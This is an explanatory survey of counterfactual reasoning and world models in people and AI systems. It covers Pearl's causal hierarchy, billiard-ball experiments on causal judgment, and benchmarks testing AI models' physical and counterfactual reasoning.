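# Context and counterfactual reasoning in AI systems and in people

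## What it means to model a situation and to ask what would have happened

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would have happened in an observed case if one thing had been different. A driver who sits in slow traffic for an hour and concludes that the freeway would have been quicker is reasoning counterfactually, and so is a doctor going back over a treatment that failed. Such reasoning depends on context, meaning the facts about a situation, stated or not, that determine what a request means and what an action will do. Psychologists and philosophers studied how people understand context and reason counterfactually long before engineers needed AI systems to do the same. Engineers need this because an AI system that drives a car, controls a robot or carries out tasks on a computer has to act in situations that nobody has fully described to it.

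*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Anyone who looks at it assumes there is a pool below the edge of the frame and expects a splash within a second or two. The viewer also knows that the same dive over dry concrete would end in disaster. None of this is in the picture, and Oh attributes all of it to an internal model of how the world works.

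### The small-scale model

The best-known version of the idea comes from Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who spent the war years studying how people cope with cockpits and control panels, according to the Science Museum Group's entry *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914–1945*. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives and prepare for events before they happened. An engineer with such a model can discover that a bridge is too weak without building it and sending a train across. *What are mental models?* recounts that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described something similar in 1896, in which a reasoner forms a diagram of how things stand and experiments on it.

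Craik meant the word "model" almost literally. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds oscillations of different frequencies, as the tide does, to predict the height of the water at a chosen place and hour. For Craik, a model is something that works like its object in the respects that concern its user. On this view, thinking translates events into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation or an act. He warned that every model is an analogy and will break down somewhere.

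AI researchers have turned this into a formula. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) a world model takes a state of the world *s* and an action *a* and produces the next state *s′*:

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

The tilde means that the model draws the next state from a range of possible states, each with its own probability. Feeding each result back into the model with another action produces an imagined course of events. A planner can generate several of these and pick the action with the best predicted consequences. Oh also points out that an agent that has learned how its surroundings respond to actions can reuse that knowledge when the goal changes, whereas an agent that learns purely by trial and error learns what works in one task.

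In practice, no agent sees the whole state. A driver, for example, cannot see a child behind a parked van. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore includes an internal belief about the current state, which the agent revises as new observations come in.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use tic-tac-toe to distinguish a world model from a large store of facts. A program that listed every sequence of moves with the resulting board would predict the board perfectly, but they see little use in saying it has a model of the game. If the board gained a row, the list would no longer work, while a player who knows the rules could carry on. They say a network has a world model only if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal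 activity, and that state is not just as easy to read from the raw input. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns camera images into motor commands. If the robot's position on a floor plan can be read from the activity in between, the network has a world model in their sense.

That sense requires only a representation of how things stand and leaves out the effects of actions. Other writers want more, and the Shanghai team concedes that the field has no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers judge a model by how well it predicts the course of events. The Shanghai team puts understanding first, arguing that a video generator can produce a convincing future while getting hidden facts, or the effect of an intervention, wrong. Oh distinguishes explicit models, which engineers can run forward as a separate component, from implicit ones, whose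 regularities are spread through a network's parameters. For both people and machines, a world model can be defined as an internal representation of how a situation works that can be used to predict what happens next and what actions would do.

### Context

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) explores the hypothesis that people build small models as they need them, from whatever is relevant to the task. If so, what they include matters a great deal. The philosopher Nelson Goodman found that this is hard to specify even for an ordinary sentence such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The sentence is true only if there is oxygen, the match is dry, the wind is light and the striking surface is rough enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the list as open-ended. People rarely state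 these conditions, but they notice when one fails.

Oxygen and dry matches belong to the unstated physical and practical facts of a situation, along with the diver's pool and the closing time of a shop. (AI researchers met a relative of this difficulty early on, in the frame problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged.)

Context also includes the purposes of the people involved. Someone who asks for a knife at dinner wants a different knife from someone trying to open a parcel. People can also use the same sentence to ask different questions, depending on their purposes. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command in the Korean War. It sounds right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, and catapults if it is about his weaponry.

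The situation also includes the system's own circumstances, such as where it is running, which tools and permissions it has, how reliable its instruments are, and whether its commands reach real equipment or a simulation. The system's inputs may not reveal whether it is in a simulation, just as a pilot may see the same dials in a flight simulator as in an aircraft.

This is a working division, and the literature has no agreed definition of context to compare it with. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates models of the physical world from models of an agent's internal states, intentions and preferences, which is fairly close to the split between physical facts and purposes. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) contrasts general causal relations with those in a concrete situation. For example, smoking raises the risk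 of lung cancer, but it may not have caused a particular patient's cancer. The kinds of context also overlap. Who owns a computer is a practical fact, and it is also part of the circumstances of a program connected to that computer.

Research on human operators has a more settled vocabulary. In 1995 Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely status into the near future. The field grew mainly out of aviation accident investigations, according to *Situational Awareness*, a page by the engineers' association IEEE. For example, a pilot on approach reads the altimeter, realises that the aircraft is too low, and foresees that it will hit the ground short of the runway. Misreading the altimeter and failing to understand a correct reading can both cause a crash, but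 they call for different training.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Projection uses the present situation to predict what will happen. Asking what an action would change, or would have changed, requires further tools, many of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges questions about cause and effect on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

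Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can see this in its sales records. This is written P(y | x), the probability of *y* given that we have observed *x*.

An intervention question is about what would happen, on average or in general, if someone changed something, such as if a shop doubled its price. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone sets *x* to a value instead of finding it at that value. Old sales figures are not enough to answer the question, even if the price has been that high before, because the shop may have raised it during a shortage, when customers were already behaving differently.

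A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in an observed case if one thing had been different and all other circumstances the same. One example is "Did the aspirin stop my headache?" The notation is P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that *y* would have occurred under *x*, given that *x′* and *y′* actually occurred.

Anyone who can answer questions on a higher level can answer those below it, but Pearl's central point is that the reverse isn't true. No amount of observation alone can show the effects of interventions. A controlled trial can show them, but not how a particular treated patient would have fared without the drug, because nobody can rerun the trial on the same patient.

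Confounders are a major reason why the correlation between an action and an outcome can misstate the action's effect. A confounder is a factor that influences both. Suppose that half the pupils in a school are keen and half are not, and that an after-school programme raises any pupil's chance of passing an exam by ten percentage points, from 70% to 80% for keen pupils and from 40% to 50% for the others. Nine in ten keen pupils attend, compared with one in ten of the others. As a result, 77% of those who attend pass, compared with 43% of those who don't. The programme appears to raise the pass rate by 34 percentage points, more than three times its real effect, because keen pupils are more likely to attend and would be more likely to pass even without the programme.

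The remedy is to compare like with like, and then weight each group by its share of the whole school:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here *z* is keenness. The formula gives 65% with the programme and 55% without it, which recovers the ten-point difference. It works only if someone has measured keenness and there are no other confounders. Assigning pupils at random avoids the need to measure keenness, since the assignment is unrelated to how keen they are.

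Pearl's general tool is the structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced by its causes and some unobserved factors. The equations look like school algebra, but they run in one direction, with the right-hand side producing the left. An ordinary equation relating rain and mud cannot express that rain causes mud and not the reverse. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The variable's former causes then no longer affect it.

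### One equation, two answers

Imagine that the yield of a plot of land, measured against some local norm, follows the equation

Y = 2X + U

where X is the number of bags of fertiliser and U stands for everything else about that plot in that season, such as soil, drainage and weather. Over all plots U averages 0, and it does not depend on how much fertiliser anyone applies. A farmer spreads one bag and gets a yield of 5. What would the yield have been with three bags?

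The calculation has three steps, for which Pearl uses the names abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Abduction:** infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3. This was a good plot in a good year.
2. **Action:** change the action. Set X to 3, whatever reasons the farmer had for using one bag.
3. **Prediction:** compute the new outcome, keeping the U from the abduction step. Y = 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

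An agronomist who wants to know what three bags yield in general should expect 6, because without evidence from a particular plot, U stays at its average of 0. That is the correct answer for a plot drawn at random, and 9 is still correct for that farmer's plot in that season. The difference of 3 is the hidden disturbance, an unobserved factor that affected the yield on the farmer's plot.

A survey could give yet another figure. If farmers with better land also buy more fertiliser, the plots that received three bags will average more than 6, because the average U on those plots is above 0.

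The essay *What is a counterfactual* explains the difference through games of chance, where the answer depends on whether we keep the same die roll. Say I bet on a two and the die shows five. If I had bet on five, I would certainly have won, because the roll stays the same. But a policy of betting on five wins only one time in six, because each bet gets a new roll.

In practice, the evidence rarely determines U exactly. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) describe a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard, in Los Angeles, instead of the freeway and gets home after an hour of crawling traffic. The hour may be evidence of a brush fire that slowed the whole city, or of trouble on that one road, and the estimate for the freeway depends on which. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to the two routes would give an average time for each, but not this driver's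 time on the freeway that evening. When several explanations remain possible, abduction gives a probability for each value of U, as Pearl (2013) explains in *Structural counterfactuals*, so the answer is also a probability distribution.

"The rest of the circumstances the same" also needs care, because it cannot mean every other fact. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through the case of a student, Joe, with X for time in a remedial programme, H for homework and Y for exam score, each in standard deviations from the average:

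H = 0.5X + U<sub>H</sub>

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U<sub>Y</sub>

Joe's time in the programme is X = 0.5, his homework is H = 1 and his score is Y = 1.5, so both of his unobserved terms are 0.75. If he had doubled his homework to 2, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. If he had instead doubled his time in the programme to 1, his homework would have risen to 1.25, because the programme encourages homework, and his score would have been 1.95. The unobserved terms stay fixed, and every variable that depends on the changed one gets a new value.

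This also deals with part of Goodman's puzzle. The unlit match and the oxygen are both facts about the actual case, but lighting depends on striking and the oxygen doesn't, so the model recomputes whether the match lights and keeps the oxygen fixed. The answer depends on having the right equations, and records of what happened are often not enough to determine which equations are right.

The philosopher David Lewis offered an alternative that needs no equations. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A happens. Critics ask what "similar" means, and Pearl prefers to base counterfactuals on the mechanisms.

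Pearl says the evidence for his theory as an account of human reasoning is mixed, and he does not claim to have shown that people think in structural equations.

### How AI models learn, and what acting asks of them

A language model first learns to predict text. Training compares its guess at the next word, or fragment of a word, with the real one and adjusts its parameters, which can number in the billions, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good responses, and with rewards for correct answers and completed tasks, so that it follows instructions, reasons at length and uses tools. Models that learn from video predict later frames from earlier ones. Some predict a compressed description of the later frames instead, which is the approach favoured by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The Shanghai team observes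 that ordinary footage contains a lot of implicit physics, such as that objects persist when they pass out of sight and that solid things keep their shape. But a model meant for control also has to learn how the next state depends on the action, and footage alone seldom records who did what.

In 2018 Pearl argued that systems which only fit observed data remain at the level of association. His conclusion about the machines of that time does not transfer directly to later ones, because text includes people's reports of experiments and explanations of causes, and a model that trains by acting, in a simulator or with software tools, learns from the results of its own interventions. Researchers disagree about how much of a world model this training produces. An April 2026 article in Mint quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who equates training a language model with learning a world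 model, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who calls such models "wordsmiths in the dark".

A system that acts must understand the context before it acts and reason about counterfactuals afterwards. Suppose a user tells a program to free some space on a computer, and the program deletes the largest folder, which held the only copy of a thesis. To foresee the loss, the program would have had to predict what deleting the folder would do, taking into account the thesis, which the instruction did not mention. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, has proposed giving that task to a separate AI that takes no actions. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), this second system would weigh rival theories of the world by their probability and estimate the risk of each action that an agent proposes.

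Once the program has deleted the folder, the useful questions are counterfactual. Would the thesis have survived if the program had asked first, or would the disk have failed that afternoon anyway? A developer who gets the answer wrong will repair the wrong part of the system. Civil courts apply much the same test when they ask whether the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's act.

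## Whether the ball would have gone in: how people and machines judge physical events

In football, a defender's deflection into his own net counts as an own goal only if the shot was not already on target. The touch may look the same either way, so the decision depends on where the ball would have gone without him. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues suggest that people judge causes in much the same way, and they tested the idea with billiard balls.

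Process theories hold that people judge causation by looking for something that passes from cause to effect, such as the momentum one billiard ball gives another. Rival counterfactual theories hold that people ask whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Earlier experiments gave some support to both.

### Two balls and a gate

In each of the experiment's 18 video clips, ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. The clips vary in how clearly B goes in or misses, and in how clearly it would have gone in or missed without A. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that A had caused B to go through the gate or, when B missed, that A had prevented B from going through.

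The best evidence against a pure process theory comes from related experiments by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), described in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*. They showed people pairs of situations in which the same thing happened but different things would have happened without the collision. People's judgments differed dramatically within pairs, but should have been about the same if people attended only to the momentum that passed between the balls. Slides by Gerstenberg report similar results from a 2014 experiment. Agreement that A had prevented B from going in averaged 9 in one case and 89.7 in the other, and agreement that A had caused it to go in averaged 86.7 and 18.6.

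The researchers' counterfactual simulation model turns the own-goal rule into a calculation. It uses the physics engine that generated the clips, a program that works out how objects move and collide. The model removes ball A from the scene and reruns B's motion from the moment the two would have collided. At each time step it adds a small random error to B's direction, to represent people's uncertainty about where the ball would go. It repeats this many times and counts how often B goes through the gate.

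Suppose that B missed in reality but goes through in 90 of 100 reruns. The outcome changed in 90% of them, so the model predicts strong agreement that A prevented B from going in. If B had really gone through, the same reruns would show a changed outcome only 10% of the time, and the model would predict that few people think A caused it. In symbols:

P(A → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here *e* is what happened to B, *e′* is what happens to it in a rerun, and *S* is the physical information about the actual event.

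Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues that counterfactual reasoning requires a mental model of the world, the ability to change something in that model, and the ability to simulate what follows. These are close to Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. Abduction is easy with these clips because anyone can see where B is and how it is moving, and no hidden disturbance acts on it. The random error in the reruns therefore comes from the observer.

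The 2017 experiment put ten people in each of three groups. One group rated whether B would have gone through the gate without A, and the model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. This result is a little less impressive because the researchers had chosen the amount of random error that gave the best fit. A second group rated causation and prevention without hearing any what-if question. The researchers predicted these ratings from the first group's answers instead of the simulation, and the correlation was again 0.92, so the second group's causal judgments closely followed other people's what-if answers. How narrowly B actually missed or went in had no detectable effect on the causal judgments.

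### Where people looked

The third group judged only what had happened, such as whether B had completely missed the gate. An eye tracker recorded where everyone looked. The researchers counted an eye movement as counterfactual if, before the collision, it landed near the path that B would have taken without A. Counterfactual eye movements made up 22% of all eye movements in the what-if group, 23% in the causal group and 6% in the group that judged the outcome.

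In a second analysis, which classified looks throughout the clip, the causal group looked along B's alternative path most often when B would have only just gone in or only just missed, which is when an extra look is most useful. The more of these looks a person made, the better the model fitted their judgments (a correlation of 0.79, though from only ten people).

Gerstenberg and his colleagues acknowledge that the eye movements they counted before the collision reflect prediction, whereas a counterfactual concerns something already past. They argue that participants knew what question was coming, so the best time to work out B's path without A was while B was still on it. The eye movements are good evidence that people work out the alternative path without being told to, but weaker evidence that people mentally rewind an event once it is over.

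The simple comparison also fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In an election won by a thousand votes, no single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to say the votes didn't cause the victory. Later versions of the model therefore also account for how the outcome came about, for instance by simulating what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different instead of absent. In the 2021 experiments, the fuller model fitted people's judgments better than a set of rules based on features of what actually happened.

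### A physics engine in the head

The billiard-ball model borrows from a much broader theory. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads and run it on a rough estimate of the scene. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person would simulate it repeatedly, with the blocks in slightly different positions each time to allow for imperfect eyesight. The more often the simulated tower collapsed, the more confident the person would be that the real one will fall.

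The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus dispute how much simulation explains in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015). They report that simulation with some random error fits people's judgments about colliding balls well in many studies. But they also discuss an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around and continually updated their guess about where it would end up. Simulation accounted for most of the guesses. The exceptions were layouts in which the walls alone determined the answer, for example by shutting the ball in, so that there was no need to follow its bounces. In these layouts, people responded much earlier than the simulation model predicted.

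People also make errors that a good simulator should not make. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) asked students to draw the path of a pendulum's ball after someone cuts the string. Some drew the ball falling straight down when the string was cut at the lowest point of the swing, where the ball moves fastest. Random error in a simulator would scatter the drawings around the correct curve, but it would not lead a whole group of people to leave out the sideways motion.

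Ludwin-Peery, Bramley, Davis and Gureckis (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found an error that is even harder to explain by mental simulation. They showed people physical scenes and asked for the probability of a single event, or of that event together with another. People consistently gave the combination the higher probability, though it can't be more probable than the single event. Every simulated run in which both events occur is also a run in which the first occurs, so someone who counted runs of one simulation would never make this error.

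Defenders of the theory reply that people simulate only part of a scene. Bass, Smith, Bonawitz and Ullman (2021) built a model that simulates only the objects that seem relevant to the question. People asked about one event may leave out an object that affects it, but include that object when the question also mentions a second event. The two answers then come from different simulations and need not be consistent. The model fitted people's judgments very well on scenes like those in *Broken Physics*.

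This is a reasonable reply, since nobody can mentally simulate everything in view. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can fit many more patterns of error unless it specifies in advance what people leave out. The evidence for simulation is strongest for small, uncluttered scenes such as two balls and a gate. In other cases people seem to use shortcuts, some better than simulation and some worse.

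### Which event people undo

The researchers told the what-if group to imagine the scene without ball A. After a real accident, nobody gives such an instruction, so people have to choose for themselves what to change, and their choices follow a pattern.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *The Simulation Heuristic* (1982), described a man who dies when another driver runs a red light. In one version of the story, he left work at his usual time but took an unusual route home. In another, he took his usual route but left early. Readers completing a sentence that began "If only" changed the route far more often in the first version, and the departure time more often in the second. They tended to change whatever had been unusual back to normal, though changing either the route or the time would have saved him in both versions, as would reaching the junction a few seconds later.

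When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they also tend to change things that someone could have controlled. The psychologist Ruth Byrne reviews the evidence in *The Rational Imagination* (2005). In one experiment, participants read about a man who gets home too late to save his wife after several delays, including an obstruction on the road and a stop at a bar for a beer. They mostly imagined that he had not stopped at the bar.

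Byrne thinks this is sensible, because people can change a controllable event next time. But people go wrong when they treat how easily they can imagine an event changing as evidence of how much it mattered. Someone reviewing an industrial accident may imagine an operator making a different decision, because the actual one was unusual, and overlook an alarm that fails every week, because its failure has come to seem normal. Reviewers can guard against this by first listing the conditions of the accident, including the normal ones, and then asking what would have happened if each had been different.

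### Models given people's experiments

At least one group has tested AI models on the same ball collisions that people judged. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023), Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, still images of the 18 scenes with the balls' paths drawn in. The models rated whether the ball had entered the gate and whether it would have done so without the collision, using the same scale of 0 to 100 as the original participants. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings. The task was not quite the same for the models, because a still image with drawn paths is easier to read than a moving clip.

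In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count that study among those in which models diverged substantially from people. Their project, whose many authors include Gerstenberg, is much larger. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment they squared the correlation between the model's average answers and people's, so that 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none.

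On video experiments the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.43. On the smaller set of experiments where Wu and colleagues could estimate people's reliability, Gemini scored 0.23, while people's reliability was 0.92. Reliability here means how well the averages from one half of the participants predict those from the other half. Gemini matched people better on text, scoring 0.59 on both sets, and its weakest topic was physical reasoning.

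Errors in converting the experiments explain little of this. Wu and colleagues reran 15 of them with new participants, whose agreement with the original answers averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. Gemini's agreement varied widely between experiments. It reached 0.90 in one video experiment, where the new participants reached 0.81, but only 0.15 in another, where they reached 0.82.

A model can differ from people without being wrong, since many of the experiments concern matters such as blame, which have no correct answer. The original papers reported accuracy for 11 of the 258 experiments. People averaged 79% on those and Gemini 73%, which is not a statistically significant difference with so few experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also noticeably less capable than the models of late 2026. CogGym therefore shows that a model from early 2026 often judged filmed events differently from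 people, but not how often it judged them worse.

### Possible and impossible events

Other researchers test whether a model can recognise a physically impossible event. The method comes from studies of infants, who look longer when an object appears to pass through a wall or vanish behind a screen. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. Going straight is impossible if the brick is there, and changing course is impossible if it isn't, so a model cannot succeed by learning that one of the two paths looks odd.

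Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time on the main set and 92.4% on a harder set whose answers the researchers kept private. Guessing would give 50%. The best model result on the main set in 2025 was 57.5%, from V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting compressed descriptions of video. The researchers used its prediction error as a measure of surprise, which should be greater for impossible events. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly whether each video was plausible, and it reached 55.6%.

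A majority vote hides individual mistakes, so one person watching alone would probably do a little worse than 96%. In the first version of the test, people made more errors when the impossible event happened out of sight, which *IntPhys* (2018) attributed to limited attention. The models' scores were also raised, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best run from many settings. The gap of nearly 40 percentage points between people and models is too large for either choice to explain.

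High scores on the 2018 test were a poor predictor of performance on the new one. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3% on the old videos, which had simple scenes, and 53.8% on the new ones, which have moving cameras and realistic backgrounds.

In 2026 researchers studied video models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. *IntPhys 2* remained hard even with this method. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (June 2026), probes of several video generators and other video networks identified impossible events in roughly 55% to 68% of cases. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026) reports about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA 2. The same network's activity was enough to identify which of four visual styles a clip had about 98% of the time. A probe shows only that information is present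 in a network, which may not use it to make predictions. The probe scores therefore don't directly update the 2025 results, but they give little reason to think that video models now come near people on these scenes.

Meta has made it hard to inflate scores by training on the correct answers. According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, developers must submit a model's answers to find out how it did on the private set.

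### What-if questions about videos

Recognising an impossible event does not require imagining a different one. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to requiring this, with multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of people playing basketball, climbing, cooking and repairing bicycles. The researchers discarded questions that a language model could answer without the video, and they gave a model credit only if it answered two differently worded versions of a question correctly. People scored 84.8%, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.7%.

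The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers removed questions on which people's most common answer differed from the official one. More importantly, they classify only 89 of the 793 questions as counterfactual, and some of those are counterfactual only in their wording. One asks whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away, which requires spotting a spare ball on the floor. The overall gap between people and models therefore reflects how well models follow a video at least as much as how well they reason about alternatives.

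In *PhysVista*, published in October, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with questions that do change the physics. A question might ask what would happen if an icy surface were replaced with a cobbled road. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, chose the right answer 49.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 44.5%. Their predecessors Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 37.0% and 33.6%, so models are improving quickly. Opus 5.5 put the shuffled frames of a video back in order 90.7% of the time, which suggests that its difficulty with the physics questions was not in following the sequence of events.

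The results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how far below human performance a score of 49.6% is. The lack of a human score matters more here than usual because some of the wrong answers differ from the right one only in degree, and a language model wrote the questions, although people checked them.

*CaST-Bench* (May 2026) suggests that models struggle with counterfactual questions partly because they misinterpret what happened in the video. These questions were the hardest of the benchmark's four types, with models getting about 30% right. Across all four types, accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher when models were given the correct chain of causes than when they had to work it out from the video.

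### A few millimetres from the edge

A video generator predicts a physical event by generating a video of what happens next. Researchers can score the video by comparing it with a recording of the real event, as Physics-IQ does, or by rating how plausible it looks. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in rating the plausibility of videos one at a time. A model may produce the same convincing video for two scenes with opposite real outcomes, and each video will look plausible by itself.

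A test from November 2026 uses pairs of nearly identical starting images. In one image, a box sits a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table, and in the other it sits just past that point. A model passes a pair only if it predicts both outcomes correctly, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of pairs. Models can do worse than chance because they tend to generate the same outcome for both images. In pairs where the outcome of both videos was clear, they did so 72% of the time for real-world scenes and 89% for simulated ones.

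Luo and colleagues call the test counterfactual, but each answer is an ordinary prediction, and the model never has to reason back from something that happened. It only has to change its prediction when the deciding fact changes, which is less than the billiard-ball question requires.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers separated the task into reading the scene, working out what follows, and drawing it. Gemini Omni Flash could usually draw the correct outcome when the prompt stated it, passing 73.7% of pairs. The starting images also contained enough information to predict the outcome. The vision-language model Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words from the same images, got 87.3% of the real-world pairs right, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. But it was still unreliable close to the tipping point. In simulated scenes that moved past that point in small steps, its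 accuracy on the nearest steps was only 38%.

When Gemini 4 Argon was allowed to write code that measured the image, it made almost none of those errors, solving 93.3% of the real-world pairs and over 99% of the images in the simulated series. Luo and colleagues then had it rebuild each scene in a physics engine and run the simulation, which took about ten minutes per image and changed fewer than 1% of its answers. This result recalls the objection that Davis and Marcus raised about people, since simulating a box's fall adds nothing once a solver has measured how far the box hangs over the edge.

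A robot that tested its plans in one of these video models could therefore see a cup stay on a table when the real cup would fall. Luo and colleagues recommend having an agent measure the scene and call a physics solver when necessary, and using the video model only to draw the result. Developers can check a video model before relying on it by moving one object across a known tipping point and seeing whether the prediction changes. The measuring approach has so far been tested on easy tasks, where one or a few quantities decide the outcome. When several objects collide in turn, a solver may have to run the simulation after all.

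## A boat in a hidden current: why a record of what happened cannot say what would have happened

A solver can measure how far a box hangs over the edge of a table because the overhang is visible in the picture, but the current under a boat is usually hidden. Suppose a pilot steers left and the boat lands further downstream than expected. To tell whether the pilot was wrong to steer left or just unlucky, we have to work out where the boat would have landed in the same current if the pilot had steered right.

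In *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026), Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku proved that a world model trained only on records of what happened cannot determine on its own what would have happened, no matter how large the model is or how many records it has. They also derived a correction that gives a good approximate answer in many physical systems.

Their models use the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun. In a JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers describing it, and a predictor uses that list and an action to predict the list for the next image. The model doesn't have to draw the next image, so it doesn't need to reproduce every ripple on the water.

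The same action in the same visible situation can lead to different results, so a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average. For the boat, that is the average over all the currents it might meet, which is the best forecast available before the trip. Where the boat lands gives some information about the current, but the model's prediction for steering right stays the same.

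### Two rivers with the same records

Imagine a river with an upper and a lower jetty. Half the boats that steer left reach the upper jetty and half reach the lower one, and the same is true of the boats that steer right. Two mechanisms would each produce these records.

In one river, the whole current is strong on some trips and weak on others. A strong current carries a boat to the lower jetty whichever way it steers. In the other river, one side always has a strong current and the other a weak one, but which side is strong changes at random. A boat that steers into the strong side ends up at the lower jetty, but would have reached the upper one by steering the other way.

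Suppose a boat steered left and landed at the lower jetty. If it had steered right, it would still have landed at the lower jetty in the first river, but at the upper jetty in the second. A million more trips, or an experiment that chose each boat's direction by coin toss, would only confirm that half the boats reach each jetty. A boat steers only one way on each trip, so no record contains both outcomes for the same current.

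Balestriero and colleagues give a numerical version. A hidden quantity U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The outcome of one action is U, and the outcome of the other is either U or 1 − U. If the first action gave 0.9, the second would have given 0.9 under one mechanism and 0.1 under the other. They prove that when either mechanism could be the true one, the guess for the second outcome with the smallest worst-case squared error is 0.5, whatever the first outcome was.

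Training a generative model on the records doesn't determine where the boat would have landed under the other action. Such a model produces varied landings from random numbers, so one could find the number that reproduces the observed landing and feed it back in with the other action. The answer depends on which landings the model assigns to the same number, and the records don't determine that. If someone reversed the order of the random numbers for steering right, the model would produce the same landings just as often and fit the records equally well, but each number would pair the landing from steering left with a different landing from steering right.

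### How general the problem is

The boat is an example of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Pearl sorted questions into three levels and had long argued that answers on one level do not determine the answers on the level above. The theorem shows that for almost any structural causal model, there is another that gives the same answers on a lower level and different answers on a higher one. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

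Computing power cannot make up for the missing information. A medical trial, for example, may find that half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the drug caused a treated patient's death.

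The theorem covers what data can establish without any knowledge of the mechanism. Bareinboim and colleagues also study at length what can be established with partial knowledge, such as which variables can affect which. Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* similarly allows for partial knowledge. It says that computing a counterfactual requires structural equations or "properties of such models", and physics supplies a suitable property for the boat.

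### What physics adds

During a short step, the boat moves because its engine pushes it and because the current pushes it. Let *s* be its starting position, *h* the duration of the step, *v(a)* the velocity the engine gives it under action *a*, and *w* the velocity the current gives it. Then

new position = s + h·v(a) + h·w + terms of order h²

Steering changes *v* and leaves *w* alone. Subtracting the outcome of steering left from the outcome of steering right gives

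outcome(right) − outcome(left) = h·v(right) − h·v(left) + terms of order h²

The current has dropped out, apart from the small terms at the end. The difference between the model's two predictions is nearly the same, because the average current affects both predictions almost equally. This leads to the correction:

estimated outcome(a′) = observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

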